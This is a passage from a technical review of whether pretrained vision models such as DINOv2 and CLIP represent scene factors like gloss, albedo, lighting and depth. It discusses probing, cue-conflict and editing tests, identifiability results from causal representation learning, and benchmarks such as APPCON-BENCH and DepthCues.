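*DINOLight* (2026) uses DINOv2 features in a system that removes shadows and uneven lighting from photographs, and describes itself as the first to use them for this task. The features may help because they contain information about the light. They may also help by identifying objects and surfaces, which the rest of the system can use to infer what a wall or a table should look like under even lighting.

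Systems that estimate albedo often start from a pretrained image generator. Corbi and colleagues train Stable Diffusion XL on about 100,000 rendered images of rooms with known albedo. They find that adding a shading map as input helps more than adding a map of surface normals, because the shading map shows which changes in brightness come from the light. As with Vision Banana, this training changes the generator, so the results are weak evidence about the original model. The same applies to models trained to relight scenes.

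A direct test would be to render the same rooms many times, changing the light and the paint separately. A probe trained on some rooms would then predict the albedo of walls in others. If its prediction for a wall did not change with the light, the features would separate albedo from shading at least well enough for a probe to recover albedo.

### Gloss

Researchers have run this kind of controlled experiment on gloss, mostly with small networks trained for the purpose. For *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss*, Storrs, Anderson and Fleming (2021) rendered 10,000 images of bumpy surfaces, each either glossy or nearly matte. The bumps, their depth and the surface colour varied at random, and each surface appeared under one of six natural lighting environments.

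They trained ten networks on these images without labels. Each network compresses an image into ten numbers and uses them to help predict the image pixel by pixel. A linear classifier on the ten numbers distinguished glossy from matte surfaces in new images with 99.3% accuracy, against 99.4% for networks trained on gloss labels. It also identified the lighting environment much better from the networks trained without labels than from those trained with them. So learning to predict images was enough to make gloss and lighting linearly readable, at least for images with one kind of surface and two levels of gloss.

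#### Errors shared with people

Storrs and colleagues also compared the networks' gloss estimates with twenty people's ratings of 50 new surfaces. They used each image's distance from the classifier's boundary as the network's estimate. These estimates explained 84% of the variance in the ratings, compared with 40% for networks trained on gloss labels and 73% for the true reflectance.

The networks' gloss readings can predict people's judgments better than the true reflectance does because they contain some of the same errors. When Storrs and colleagues kept the material fixed and made the bumps deeper, observers usually judged the surface to be glossier. Networks trained without labels reproduced the general pattern of these judgments in 18 of 20 image sequences. Their readings therefore changed with shape while the material stayed the same, which a measure of the material's gloss should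 not do. The researchers had picked sequences for which the networks predicted such errors, so the experiment doesn't show how common the errors are.

The reading seems to depend on highlights. A weighted sum of their coverage, contrast and sharpness correlates with the reading at 0.80, and weakening any of the three in an image lowers the reading. Deeper bumps can change all three even when the material stays the same.

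The researchers also edited the ten numbers directly, moving an image's code in steps across the boundary between matte and glossy and generating a new image with the network at each step. Observers' gloss rankings closely followed the steps, whether the code moved toward matte or toward glossy. The direction across this boundary therefore affects the gloss of the images the network generates, as well as allowing a classifier to detect gloss. But the observers ranked only gloss, so the experiment doesn't show whether the shape and lighting stayed the same.

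Storrs and colleagues tested a network trained to classify 1.2 million photographs, the closest in their study to a broadly pretrained model. They rendered 40 pairs of surfaces with the same material but different relief or lighting, and observers chose the glossier surface in each pair. The classifier's features predicted these choices with a correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.70 for the networks trained without labels. Features learned from ordinary photographs therefore contain some of the information behind human gloss judgments.

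#### Does generative training help?

The networks trained without labels and those trained on gloss labels differed in both architecture and training goal. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with a single architecture. Its networks can both classify an image and estimate how probable the image is. A setting α fixes the balance between these two goals, from only classification at 0 to only modelling the images at 1. The researchers trained two networks at each of 11 values of α on Storrs and colleagues' images, then compared the networks' gloss readings with the same 50 human ratings.

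The readings matched people best at α = 0.5, where they also beat both original types of network. Pure classification did better than pure image modelling, the reverse of the 2021 result. This suggests that image modelling's original advantage came at least partly from the architecture. The lighting environment and the depth of the bumps were also easiest to read from networks near the middle of the range.

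#### Judging gloss and measuring reflectance

Matching human judgments of gloss is easier than recovering the material. In *Human gloss perception reproduced by tiny neural networks*, Morimoto, Akbarinia and colleagues (2026) rendered 3,888 images by combining 36 shapes, 36 lighting environments and three viewpoints. The 295 observers largely agreed with one another, and one person's judgments typically correlated at 0.86 with the average of the others. But the observers' average judgments correlated at only 0.52 with the true reflectance.

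A single-filter network trained on these human judgments predicted them for new shapes or new lighting with a correlation of 0.65. The true reflectance was harder to recover. A three-layer network's correlation with it stayed below 0.70 even with about 380,000 additional training images. ResNet18, a deeper network, reached about 0.9 with the extra images, but its correlation with the human judgments remained below 0.5.

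Agreement with people is weak evidence that a network separates gloss from shape and light, because a single filter can achieve much of that agreement. The 99.3% accuracy in Storrs and colleagues' experiment is better evidence, but the task was easier than estimating intermediate levels of gloss under dozens of lights.

Training data can also create a false gloss feature. Jimenez-Navarro, Masia and Serrano (2026), in *Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering*, trained an image generator without labels on pictures of painted objects. In their first dataset, each level of gloss came from a different hand-painted sphere, and the generator began to group images by brushstroke instead of gloss. They then made 10,080 new pictures with the same strokes at every level of gloss. In the generator trained on these, one layer mainly controlled gloss and another painting style.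 Large photograph collections are not corrected in this way, so they keep any habitual pairing of gloss with objects or lighting.

### When shape or light changes

Vision-language models pass an image encoder's features to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. With these models, researchers can test large pretrained systems on materials without training a probe. For *APPCON-BENCH*, Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia (2026) rendered single objects on a wooden surface, using 135 materials, ten shapes and six lighting environments. The benchmark has 3,000 trials in five tasks. The researchers collected seven answers per trial from people and from each of 12 open-weight models.

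In the basic task, the viewer sees a reference object and picks which of two candidates has the same material. Both candidates differ from the reference in either lighting or shape. A second version adds images for context, and a third also adds another candidate. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for people and for Qwen3.8-27B, the best model on these tasks.

| Task | People, new light | Qwen3.8, new light | People, new shape | Qwen3.8, new shape |
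|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two candidates | 77.3 | 79.9 | 83.1 | 74.1 |
| Two candidates, with context | 74.4 | 76.8 | 80.1 | 72.3 |
| Three candidates, with context | 62.1 | 63.1 | 65.3 | 55.8 |

Qwen3.8 does slightly better than people when the light changes but clearly worse when the shape changes. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues note that the artificial shapes, such as spheres with ridges or bumps, may explain part of this gap. The weakest models, two versions of LLaVA-1.6, score 50% when choosing between two candidates, the same as guessing.

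In another task, people and models see two objects and judge whether they have the same material, which looks glossier and which looks more metallic. The best model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, is right 71.2% of the time, compared with 63.3% for people. Qwen3.8 scores 68.3%, but it is biased towards answering "same". In pairs with different material properties, when people reported a difference in both gloss and metallic look, they still called the materials the same 14% of the time. Qwen3.8 did so 39.5% of the time when it reported both differences.

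Most of the models showed a similar bias when up to two of six candidates could be correct. They selected too many candidates in 40–50% of trials, compared with 30% for people. Qwen3.8 selected exactly the right set in 11% of trials, while people did so in 21%.

These answers don't show whether the errors arise because the image encoder loses information about the material or because the language model fails to use it. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues suggest that better encoders partly explain why newer models do better, since Qwen3-VL's encoder is based on SigLIP 2, while LLaVA-1.6 uses CLIP. But the two systems also have different language models. Training a probe on the frozen encoders with the same renderings would help separate the two explanations.

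## What separates a scene variable from a correlated feature

Storrs and colleagues' gloss classifier was highly accurate, but its output also changed with the depth of the bumps. Four tests, ordered from weakest to strongest, help distinguish this kind of correlated feature from a scene variable.

| Test | What the researcher does | Example with the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Fits a probe and scores it on new images of the same kind | The probe reads the lamp's distance in unfamiliar rooms |
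| Cue conflict | Applies the same probe where the usual cues point the wrong way | The lamp stands on a stack of books, higher in the frame but no farther away |
| New range | Applies the same probe to values outside its training range | A probe trained on lamps 2 to 4 metres away reads one at 8 metres |
| Editing | Changes the feature inside the model and checks the output | The lamp comes closer, so it looks larger and hides more of the wall |

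*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions for a robot-control model. It calls a property weakly decodable if a probe can read it from familiar inputs, and strongly decodable if the same probe still works after a targeted change to the input. The property is steerable if editing the activations makes the model act as it would after that change.

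The editing test can require several factors to change together. An edit that brings the lamp closer but leaves its shadow in place fails.

A probe can fail the new-range test even when the model has the variable. Suppose a feature stores inverse distance, u = 1/d, and a linear probe for d is trained on lamps at 2 and 4 metres. The line through those two points is d̂ = 6 − 8u. It predicts 3.33 metres for a lamp at 3 metres, a modest error, but 5 metres for a lamp at 8 metres and −2 metres for a lamp at 1 metre. A linear probe trained to predict 1/d would pass the same test.

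### A probe that reads height in the frame

Cue conflicts matter because a probe can score well on depth using only a strongly correlated cue. Let d be depth and y be height in the frame, both rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose their correlation in ordinary photographs is 0.9. If a feature encodes only y, the best linear probe is d̂ = 0.9y, with an R² of 0.9² = 0.81.

Now apply the same probe to images in which height and depth are independent, for instance because someone has put lamps on shelves and floors at random:

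mean squared error = E[(d − 0.9y)²] = 1 + 0.81 = 1.81

R² = 1 − 1.81 = −0.81

The probe now does much worse than a constant guess. Refitting it on the new images raises R² to zero, because height no longer predicts anything.

A model that encodes some depth can also score low on this test. If we add a second feature, d + n, where n is random noise with variance 1, the best probe on ordinary photographs gives it a weight of 0.16 and height a weight of 0.76, for an R² of 0.84. On the independent images, that probe's R² falls to −0.30, but a probe refitted on those images ignores height and gets 0.50 from the same features. The original probe relied on height because height was the better predictor in its training data. Researchers therefore need the fixed probe's score to see what that probe used and the refitted probe's score to see what else the features contain.

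Bhardwaj and colleagues ran into this problem with π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. Their linear probe read task progress, the share of the task still to be done, with an R² of 0.95. When they changed the instruction, for example from moving a pear to moving an apple, the reading hardly changed, although the arm was making no progress on the new task. They then trained a probe on a later layer and included examples with swapped instructions. This probe responded to the swap, but its R² on ordinary inputs fell to 0.33. Its response is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers labelled every swapped example as zero progress, so the probe could succeed by detecting that the arm's behaviour doesn't match the instruction.

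### Editing a generator and editing an encoder

An image generator produces a picture after each edit, so a researcher who edits the lamp's depth feature can see whether the lamp grew, whether its shadow followed and whether the wall changed colour. If the room is rendered, the researcher can also compare the picture with the correct result, a render of the same room with the lamp actually moved. Bhardwaj and colleagues use this kind of comparison to define their measure of steerability, which is the average difference between the model's output after an edit and its output for an input that really changed.

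An encoder such as DINOv2 outputs features rather than a picture, so the edit has to be tested by its effect on a later judgement. For example, if a language model answers questions from the encoder's features, editing them to bring the lamp closer should change its answer to "Is the lamp nearer than the chair?" but not its answer about the lamp's colour. The judgement can't come from the probe that supplied the edit's direction, because moving features along a probe's weights automatically changes that probe's output, whether or not any later layer uses the information.

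A probe can rely on features that have little effect on a model's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a language model that judges statements true or false, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features of which only a few are active at once. The features that a probe weighted most overlapped only weakly with those that most affected the model's answer. Ablating features that only the probe relied on disrupted the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour. Ablating features that both relied on flipped the model's answer substantially more often than ablating the same number of random features.

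### The direction that reads a factor and the direction that changes it

An edit also needs a direction, and the obvious choice, the probe's weights, is often wrong. Take a model with two features that mix depth and light:

h₁ = depth + 0.8 · light

h₂ = 0.6 · light

In matrix form, h = A·s, with s = (depth, light) and A = [[1, 0.8], [0, 0.6]]. Linear probes read both factors perfectly:

light = 1.67 · h₂

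depth = h₁ − 1.33 · h₂

The depth probe's weights are (1, −1.33). The second weight is large, although h₂ has no depth component, because it subtracts light's contribution to h₁. Adding this weight vector to the features lowers h₂ by 1.33, which a later layer would process as a large drop in light. Changing depth alone moves the features along (1, 0), the first column of A.

| Vector added to the features | Change in depth | Change in light |
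|---|---|---|
| (1, −1.33), the depth probe's weights | 2.78 | −2.22 |
| (0.36, −0.48), the same direction, scaled to add 1 to depth | 1.00 | −0.80 |
| (1, 0), the first column of A | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The last two edits both raise the depth probe's reading by exactly 1, so the probe can't distinguish them. Only a check on light reveals the side effect.

Neuroscientists met the same problem earlier. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) describe two recording channels. One contains a brain signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and the other contains only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so it gives both channels equally strong weights. A surgeon who took the weights as a map of brain function could cut in the wrong place. Haufe and colleagues call the weights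 an extraction filter, and the way a signal appears across the channels an activation pattern. For one factor, the pattern is proportional to Cov(h)·w, the covariance matrix of the features times the probe's weights. In the depth and light example, if the two are independent with variance 1, this gives (1, 0), the correct direction for an edit.

But the correction depends on how the factors correlate in the images. If depth and light correlate at 0.5, Cov(h)·w becomes (1.4, 0.3), and a step along it adds 0.5 to light for each unit of depth. The correction recovers how the features change with depth in that dataset, including the effects of everything that tends to change with depth. A researcher can avoid this by using rendered scenes in which the factors vary independently, or by fitting probes for all the factors and inverting the whole matrix.

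In real networks, a probe's weights and its pattern can point in very different directions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compared them for 150 probes on two language models. The median cosine between weights and pattern was 0.30 for one model and 0.23 for the other, where 1 would mean the same direction. The patterns were also more stable. Among versions of a probe retrained on different subsets of the questions, the least similar pair of patterns typically had a cosine of 0.99, against 0.82 to 0.84 for the weights. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found a similar divergence in image classifiers, and its pattern-based directions matched the true concept directions better than the weights did.

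*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists "a linear probe can measure it" and "adding a vector can modify it" as separate definitions of a linear representation. The survey also describes a proposal to unite them by changing the inner product, which defines the angles between feature vectors. In the example with independent factors, if uᵀ Cov(h)⁻¹ v replaces the ordinary product u·v, the same vector (1, 0) can be used to measure depth and to change it.

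Bhardwaj and colleagues tried to steer π0.5 by moving its first-layer activations along the probe's weights. The outputs of probes on later layers didn't change, and the arm's actions didn't become more like those from later in the task. They conclude that task progress is not steerable. But they tested only the direction of the probe's weights at one layer, and moving the activations along the activation pattern might have had more effect.

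### Why unlabelled images leave the factors open

In these examples, the researcher knows the factors and has labels for them. Causal representation learning aims to find them without labels. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, treat an image as

X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ)

where the S are causal variables, such as the positions of the lamp and the window, and G is an unknown function that turns them into pixels. Each variable has its own mechanism, Sᵢ = fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ), which computes it from its direct causes PAᵢ and some noise Uᵢ. The place of the shadow, for instance, depends on the lamp and the light. It should be possible to change one mechanism and leave the rest intact. Someone who moves the lamp changes where the shadow falls but not the rule by which lamps cast shadows.

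Statistical independence is therefore the wrong target in general. Schölkopf and colleagues note that forks and knives tend to appear together, yet a good representation might keep them as separate variables. Depth and height in the frame are also correlated, but an editor needs to change one without changing the other.

Even when the factors really are independent, images alone can't reveal them. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove this for any smooth distribution of two or more independent factors. The simplest case has depth and light as independent normal variables with variance 1. Define two new ones:

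u = (depth + light) / √2

v = (depth − light) / √2

The variables u and v are also independent and normal with variance 1. A renderer that converts u and v back to depth and light before drawing the room produces the same pictures, equally often, as one that starts with depth and light, so no number of unlabelled pictures can show which pair is the real one. Locatello and colleagues show that every such distribution allows infinitely many of these rearrangements, in which each new factor depends on all the old ones.

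They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets of simple images, using six methods designed to separate factors. The random seed and the settings affected the results more than the method did, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels.

The theorem applies to learners with no helpful assumptions about the model or the data. Real scenes may have structure that rules out most rearrangements. Many pretrained models also learn from matched pairs, such as two crops of the same image or an image and its caption, and not just from separate images.

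### Recovery up to a linear mixture

Such pairs can be enough to recover the factors up to a linear mixture, which is the situation in the depth-and-light example. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, prove this for contrastive training, which pulls the features of paired images together and pushes those of other images apart. CLIP's objective is of this kind. They assume that:

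- the factors are spread evenly over a sphere;
- the factors of the second image in a pair scatter evenly around those of the first;
- different factors always give different images;
- the encoder reaches the lowest possible loss, with an unlimited supply of unpaired images.

The proof has three steps. With enough unpaired images, minimising the loss makes the model's distribution over pairs match the true one. The features must then preserve the dot product between any two sets of factors, up to scale. Any map of a sphere that preserves dot products is a rotation or reflection, so the features are a rotated or reflected copy of the factors.

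In simulations with ten factors, a linear map between the true factors and the learned features reached an R² of 99.4% when the assumptions held, and stayed above 98% in 11 set-ups that broke one or more of them. Recovering the factors one by one was less reliable. To measure this, Zimmermann and colleagues matched each feature to one factor and averaged the correlations. The average was at least 98.5% in seven set-ups, but fell to between 44% and 60% in three others, where the factor space was unbounded and a rotation made no detectable difference.

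*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) proves linear recovery of the underlying factors for classifiers, under its own assumptions about the classes. *Beyond DAGs* (2024) also derives a linear result for training on images with text. *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2023) allows the factors to depend on one another, but guarantees only that training recovers the factors that image and text share, as a block that may mix them in any way. Captions rarely give distances, so this result gives no reason to expect CLIP to recover depth, which fits its poor depth scores.

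The closest result to self-distillation concerns LeJEPA, which makes the features of paired views agree and keeps the overall distribution of features normal. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) assume independent, normally distributed factors that each have correlation ρ between the two views. Any feature is then a sum of a linear part, a quadratic part and so on, and the part of degree k has correlation ρᵏ between views. With ρ = 0.9, the correlation is 0.9 for a linear feature, 0.81 for a quadratic one and 0.73 for a cubic one. Maximising agreement therefore leaves only linear features. Klindt and colleagues also prove that, within the class of worlds they consider, this guarantee holds only for the normal distribution.

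For a simulated arm with two joints, the features recovered the joint angles with an R² of 0.95 when the angles varied in the assumed way. When the motions came from a trained controller instead, the angles linearly explained at most half of the variance in the features, but linear probes could still read each angle with an R² of about 0.8 at the best spacing between frames. Good decoding therefore doesn't show that the features are a linear mixture of the factors.

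DINOv2 and similar models meet the theorems' assumptions less closely, because their paired views are crops of one photograph with altered colours. These changes never move the lamp relative to the wall. The theorems show that recovery without labels is possible in principle, but experiments are needed to measure how close a given model comes.

### Is a linear mixture enough?

Zimmermann and colleagues argue that features that mix the true factors are often good enough, because a linear layer on top can undo the mixture for any task with labels. Klindt and colleagues prove that a planner working with a rotated copy of the factors finds the same best plan as one with the true factors, provided the costs don't change under rotation. Straight-line distance to a goal meets this condition, but a cost that depends only on a lamp's distance does not. Locatello and colleagues found no evidence in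 their experiments that separating the factors reduces the amount of data needed for later tasks, which also favours leaving them mixed.

According to *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026), the broader case for scale is that a model trained on very large and diverse data will develop the biases it needs for new situations by itself. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found that diversity matters more than quantity. As training sets covered more combinations of concepts, models began to represent each image as a sum of one component per concept. Uselis et al. also prove that models with this structure can generalise perfectly from a few combinations. DINO and CLIP did better than chance but far from perfectly, which suggests they have this structure only partly. If so, a smaller set of photographs with lamps in unusual places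 would help more than a larger set with lamps in the usual places.

Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) object in *DSReg* that a mixture can predict a scene perfectly and still be useless for control. If one feature combines an object's position with the lighting, a controller that may change only that feature can't move the object without also changing the light. The depth-and-light example supports them, but it also shows that whether a mixture does harm depends on which labels the researcher has. With labels for both factors, the researcher can invert the matrix, and the mixture does no harm. With labels for depth alone, the researcher can read depth perfectly and still not know which direction leaves the light unchanged. With no labels, the researcher doesn't even have a list of the factors.

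Independent component analysis (ICA) is one way to try to undo the mixture without labels. It looks for the rotation that makes the features statistically independent. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) reports that existing pretrained models learn nearly the same features each time, apart from a linear mixture that ICA can resolve in practice. But the paper distinguishes learning the same features each time from learning features that match the causes of the data, and agreement between models is evidence only of the former. ICA also fails on normally distributed factors, because every rotation of them looks the same. Klindt and colleagues can guarantee a linear mixture only for such factors, so ICA can't undo the mixture their result guarantees.

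Zheng and colleagues get around this problem by using which pixels or other measurements each factor affects. The lamp's position affects one part of the image and the light affects all of it, while a mixture of the two affects everything either one does. Their method starts from features that are already a linear mixture and picks the rotation in which each feature affects as few measurements as possible. They prove that this recovers the individual factors if no two affect exactly the same measurements and the effects don't cancel. In their tests with encoders trained from pixels, the method did as well as a rotation fitted with the true labels. But all the tests used simulated or rendered data, and some scene factors break the first condition. For example, stronger light and a longer exposure both brighten every pixel, so the method could not separate them.

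Other researchers change the data instead. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under mild assumptions, pairs of images from before and after a random change to the scene are enough to identify its factors, even if nobody records what changed. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and Wang, 2022) shows that how precisely the factors can be identified depends on the kind of change. A perfect intervention sets a factor regardless of its usual causes, as when someone places the lamp at a chosen spot. Data from such interventions identify the factors up to order and scale. Imperfect interventions, which only alter how a factor depends on its causes, leave it mixed with a few others. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) shows that in its simplest case,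 with two factors, the minimum that suffices is one perfect intervention on each.

A collection of web photographs doesn't come with such pairs. Videos contain some changes of this kind, but the camera, objects and light often change at the same time. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) takes a position between the two camps. It doesn't try to recover the full set of causes, but proves that sufficiently diverse data can reveal the particular concepts people care about.

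Researchers have tested the purpose-built methods mostly on synthetic images, which leaves a gap between theory and practice here too. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) therefore proposes a real test bed, a tunnel in which light passes through polarisers. The tunnel's data match the field's core assumptions, so a general method should work on them.

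A proof of recovery also doesn't guarantee that an edit will have the right effect. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) points out that any representation can count as causal if the researcher defines each intervention as whatever changes the matching variable. To avoid this circularity, the researcher has to decide beforehand which real action an edit stands for, then check the model's prediction against the result of that action. In the lamp example, the researcher would move the lamp half a metre towards the camera, photograph the room again and compare the photograph with the edited picture.

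## Which image cues the depth readouts rely on

In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) ran an early cue-conflict experiment on MonoDepth, a convolutional network trained to estimate depth in KITTI's road scenes. To find out which cues it used, they pasted cars into the photographs and then moved or resized them.

On a flat road, either of two measurements gives a car's distance Z:

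from size: Z = f · H / h

from position: Z = f · Y / y

Here f is the focal length in pixels, H is the car's real height, h is its height in the image, Y is the camera's height above the road, and y is how far below the horizon the car touches the road in the image. If f is 700 pixels, the camera is 1.6 metres up and the car is 1.5 metres tall, then at 20 metres the car is 52.5 pixels tall and touches the road 56 pixels below the horizon. The size formula works only if the network recognises the car and has learned how big cars are. The position formula works for any object, but it requires flat ground and a known camera angle.

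### Pasted cars in road scenes

Van Dijk and de Croon cut objects, mostly cars, out of KITTI photographs and pasted them into empty lanes in others. They simulated distances from one to three times the original, in steps of 0.1. In one set of images, both size and position changed with distance, as they would on a real road. In a second set, only the position changed, and in a third, only the size.

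When both the car's position and its size changed, MonoDepth's estimates stayed close to the correct distance. When only the position changed, the estimates followed it but were slightly too large and more scattered. When only the size changed, the estimated distance didn't change. The network therefore relied mainly on where the car met the road. The extra scatter in the position-only images suggests that size still had a small influence.

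An object's vertical position in the image gives the right distance only if the network accounts for the height of the horizon, which changes when the camera tilts. Van Dijk and de Croon cropped photographs at different heights to imitate a tilt of two to three degrees. MonoDepth's depth maps reflected on average only 71% of each shift in the horizon. In unaltered photographs, where the car's suspension and slopes in the road tilt the camera slightly, the figure was 60%. The network also undercorrected when the camera rolled to one side.

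In the example above, suppose the camera tilts enough to move everything in the picture down by 10 pixels. A network that corrected for 71% of the shift would still be off by 2.9 pixels. It would underestimate the distance to the car 20 metres away by about 1 metre, and to a car 40 metres away by almost 4 metres.

The network also had to detect where an object met the ground. Its depth map showed flat road where the researchers had pasted a fridge and a dog into the image. Both appeared once the researchers drew a dark shadow underneath, although the fridge was detected only up to the edge between its two doors. Removing the middle of a car made little difference as long as its bottom and side edges remained. Cars in KITTI nearly always have a dark shadow beneath them, so the network had probably learned to rely on that edge.

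These results concern one network and one dataset. KITTI's camera was fixed to a car driving on mostly flat roads, which makes position an unusually reliable cue. Visual foundation models learned from much more varied photographs and may combine more cues.

### Six cues and twenty models

Danier and colleagues built the DepthCues benchmark to test whether pretrained models represent the cues that people use to judge depth. It has one task for each of six cues, and the researchers trained probes for each task on the frozen features of 20 models.

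| Cue | Task | Images from | DINOv2 (%) | Best model (%) | Correlation with depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation | Locate the horizon | HLW | 79.1 | Depth Anything V2, 83.7 | 0.87 |
| Light and shadow | Match a shadow to its object | SOBA | 84.0 | Depth Anything V2, 84.7 | 0.75 |
| Occlusion | Tell whether an object is partly hidden | COCOA | 79.9 | Depth Anything V2, 81.0 | 0.58 |
| Perspective | Locate the vanishing point | NaturalScene | 94.5 | Depth Anything V2, 96.9 | 0.86 |
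| Size | Tell which of two objects is really larger | KITTI, SUN RGB-D | 83.6 | DINOv2, 83.6 | 0.89 |
| Texture gradient | Tell which part of a textured surface is nearer | Rendered, with DTD textures | 80.3 | CroCo, 92.4 | 0.73 |

The last column is the rank correlation across the 20 models between the cue score and the accuracy of a linear depth probe on NYU. It was calculated from the published scores. For the horizon and the vanishing point, a prediction counts as correct if its error is below a set threshold.

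Besides the baseline that receives only pixel coordinates, the benchmark includes a small network trained from scratch on each task, with the object masks as extra input channels. This shows how much of a task a network can learn without pretraining. The researchers also answered a random sample of the questions themselves and got 95% right.

Depth Anything V2, which was trained on depth maps, has the highest average score, followed by DINOv2, and CLIP has the lowest. MiDaS was also trained on depth maps, but it scores lower than DINO, SigLIP and DeiT III.

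DINOv2 is weak on texture gradient, the way a pattern looks finer and denser as the surface recedes. It ranks tenth on this cue, although only two models beat it on depth. Three of the top four models on this cue learned from several views of a scene. One of them is CroCo, which fills in hidden parts of one view with the help of another. Danier and colleagues suggest that this kind of training requires fine surface detail. DINOv2's later layers may lose some of that detail, since texture gradient is easiest to read after layer 6 of 12 and the other five cues after layer 9 or 12. Depth Anything V2 starts from a DINOv2 encoder and scores almost ten points higher on texture gradient, which suggests that training on depth puts more of this cue into the features.

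#### Why the correlation doesn't settle it

Models that do well on the cues also tend to do well on depth. Danier and colleagues suggest that models may use the cues to infer depth, but the correlation could have other explanations.

Better features may raise scores on both depth and cues such as shadows and vanishing points, as with depth and surface normals. The five convolutional classifiers in the benchmark all score between 60% and 63% on shadows, while every vision transformer except CLIP scores above 74%. The convolutional networks also score lowest on vanishing points and mostly do poorly on depth. Architecture alone would produce some correlation between depth and cue scores, even if no model derived depth from shadows or vanishing points.

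Danier and colleagues found that the cue scores correlate only weakly with ImageNet classification accuracy, which is some evidence that they don't simply reflect how good a model is overall. But the classification probe used only patch tokens, and with these CLIP classifies only 0.6% of ImageNet images correctly, so the probe's accuracy is a poor guide to the general quality of a model's features.

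Size judgments may in turn depend on depth, because a probe can combine depth with apparent size to work out which of two objects is really larger. This could be part of the reason the size task has the highest correlation with depth.

A model can also encode a cue without producing good depth readouts. SAM ranks third on occlusion and locates 89% of vanishing points, but it ranks only fifteenth on depth. CroCo ranks first on texture gradient but twelfth on depth.

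#### Training on the cues

Changing how well a model represents the cues is a more direct test than comparing models. Danier and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 and CLIP on the six tasks and then fitted new linear depth probes. For DINOv2, the accuracy δ₁ on NYU fell from 87.78% to 87.06%. Joining the fine-tuned features to the original ones raised it slightly, to 88.46%. Joining random noise to the original features gave 87.56%, so the gain didn't come from the larger input. CLIP followed the same pattern, with 43.78% before fine-tuning, 43.59% after and 44.32% with both sets of features.

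The size task includes some NYU photographs, which may have helped on NYU, so Depth in the Wild is a fairer test. There, with joined features, disagreement with human judgments fell from 11.99% to 11.72% for DINOv2 and from 35.25% to 33.53% for CLIP. These gains are small, and any second set of useful features might have produced them. Joining the original features to features fine-tuned on an unrelated task would show how much of the gain came from the cues.

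### Inside DINOv2's depth features

Another approach is to break a linear depth probe down by its inputs and examine what they respond to. To do this, Fel, Wang and colleagues (*Into the Rabbit Hull*, 2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of a Base-size DINOv2 for 1.4 million ImageNet images. The autoencoder approximates each token as a sum of about eight vectors, which they call concepts, chosen from a dictionary of 32,000. These sums reproduce more than 88% of the variance in the tokens.

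With this dictionary, a linear probe's depth reading becomes a sum of contributions from concepts. If a token is approximately Σ zₖdₖ, where dₖ is the vector for concept k and zₖ is how strongly the concept is active, then

w · h ≈ Σ zₖ (w · dₖ)

Fel and colleagues ranked concepts by importance, defined as a concept's average activation times w · dₖ, and examined the 100 most important for depth. This ranking favours concepts that are often active, so a concept with the same activation everywhere could rank high without helping the probe distinguish near from far.

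#### Three families of depth concepts

Fel and colleagues altered the images in ways that removed some cues and kept others, then recorded how each concept's activation changed. Local blurring suppressed shadows, edge-preserving smoothing kept the outlines of objects, and a high-pass filter emphasised the lines that show perspective. The concepts formed three clusters:

- concepts that respond to perspective, such as converging lines;
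- concepts that respond to shadows and soft gradients of light;
- concepts that respond to abrupt changes in fine detail, such as the border between a sharp and a blurred region.

Some concepts responded to several kinds of change, and the researchers don't claim the list is complete. The filters aren't perfectly selective, since blurring a shadow also blurs the texture beneath it.

Height in the frame is not on the list, but the experiment was unlikely to detect it because none of these filters moves anything in the image. Three concepts in the dictionary do encode position. They are active across the whole dataset and indicate whether a token lies towards the left, right or bottom of the image. A depth probe could use the "bottom" concept as a height cue.

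The three families therefore show that concepts important to the probe respond to recognisable depth cues, but not how much each family contributes to the depth map's accuracy. Removing one family at a time and measuring the probe's error would show that contribution.

#### Lighting in the register tokens

The version of DINOv2 that Fel and colleagues studied has four register tokens, which belong to no image patch and can store information about the whole picture. Hundreds of concepts are active only in these tokens, compared with one that is active only in the class token. Judging by the images that activate them most, the register-only concepts respond to properties such as lighting style, motion blur, wide-angle distortion and light patterns reflected by water.

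This is some of the little evidence that a large pretrained model has separate features for light, but it comes from looking at examples rather than measuring the light. A concept for "dramatic lighting" might respond to dark, high-contrast pictures without encoding where the lamp or window is. Probes that read only patch tokens would also miss whatever the registers store.

#### Directions or landmarks?

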